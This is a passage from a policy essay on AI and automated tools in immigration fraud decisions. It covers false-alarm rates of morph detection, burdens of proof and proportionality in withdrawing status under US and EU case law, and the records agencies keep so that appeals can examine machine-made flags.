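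Protection from removal during an appeal also gives dishonest applicants extra time, which makes even a hopeless appeal worth filing. Faster hearings reduce that benefit without hurting honest applicants. The time limit for an applicant's answer should start when they receive the disputed item and pause while they wait for a reply from a document's issuer.

### Withdrawing status when fraud comes to light later

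New tools allow agencies to re-examine decisions they made years ago, and errors then affect people with settled lives. Suppose an agency ran the morph detector that Ngan described over a million stored photographs, 100 of which were morphs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 72 of the morphs and 10,000 honest people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Such a search may still help an agency choose which files to examine, but the agency should not suspend anyone's status because of a flag.

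The state should have to prove its case for taking status away, even though the applicant had to prove theirs to get it. American courts require clear and convincing evidence before the government can revoke someone's citizenship for lying to get it. The lie must also have mattered. In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court decided that a criminal conviction for lying cannot lead to loss of citizenship unless the lie played some part in obtaining it. A false detail that an AI tool finds in an old file may have had no effect on the original decision.

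EU law adds a test of proportionality, which weighs the harm of withdrawing citizenship against the reason for it. Janko Rottmann, an Austrian, became German without disclosing that Austria was investigating him for fraud. He lost his Austrian nationality by becoming German, so he would be stateless if Germany withdrew the new one. The CJEU ruled in 2010 that Germany could do so because he had deceived it, but that the national court had to consider the effects on him and his family, the seriousness of the offence, the time since naturalisation and whether he could recover his old nationality. British law also allows the government to remove citizenship obtained by fraud, even if this leaves the person stateless.

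Relatives may lose status because of a fraud they did not know about. A Chinese man in the Netherlands obtained residence through a job with a company that did no business, and his wife and son received permits through him. In 2019 the CJEU held that the Dutch authorities could withdraw the family's permits, and the long-term status based on them, even though neither the wife nor the son had known of the fraud. Before withdrawing the family reunification permits, the authorities had to assess each person's circumstances, including their ties to the Netherlands.

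The same reasoning should distinguish a lie by the applicant from a mistake by officials. The wives of Cyprus's investors, for example, could lose their passports without having deceived anyone. The state's interest in correcting its own error is weaker than its interest in undoing a deception. The EU ruling against Malta concerned the design of a scheme and did not establish that any buyer had lied. An agency should record which of these situations applies before it decides what to withdraw.

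### Records that an appeal depends on

A court can't examine a flag if the agency has overwritten the software and deleted the output. For each decision that involved a machine, the agency should keep:

- the file as the applicant submitted it, with the time of receipt and a hash to show that nobody has altered it
- the name and version of the tool, its threshold and the version of any watchlist or database it searched that day
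- the full output, including the disputed item, the passage or image area that caused the flag and any rival matches
- for a language model, the instructions it received and the exact text it produced, since running it again may give a different answer
- what the officer saw, in what order, and whether they opened the original document
- each question to an issuer, the contact details that staff used and the reply
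- notices to the applicant, their answers and any translations
- the officer's reasons, written at the time of the decision
- later corrections, such as a wrong watchlist entry or a supplier's fault

The Home Office falls short on several of these points. Alsherif and Deen report that it refused to disclose the instructions for its interview-summary tool, and that neither of its asylum tools appears in the government's public register of algorithms. The only oversight mechanism they found was a feedback inbox, which the department opened after it had begun using one of the tools. A claimant's lawyer would struggle to show that a summary omitted something without first obtaining the summary.

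The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for this work. The Home Office first acted against Mr Varkey five years after his English test, and the evidence in a citizenship case may be even older. Agencies should keep the core records for as long as they can use them to withdraw someone's status, or until the last appeal ends if that is later. Long storage creates risks, because the files contain faces, fingerprints and accounts of persecution, and the logs would show a forger where the thresholds are. Agencies can store these records separately from working files, record everyone who opens them and, once nobody can contest the decision, delete material about people who appeared only as possible matches.

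Good records also help people who never appealed. If a supplier admits that one version of its detector misread diplomas from a particular country, the agency can find every refusal that relied on that version, tell those applicants and reopen their cases.
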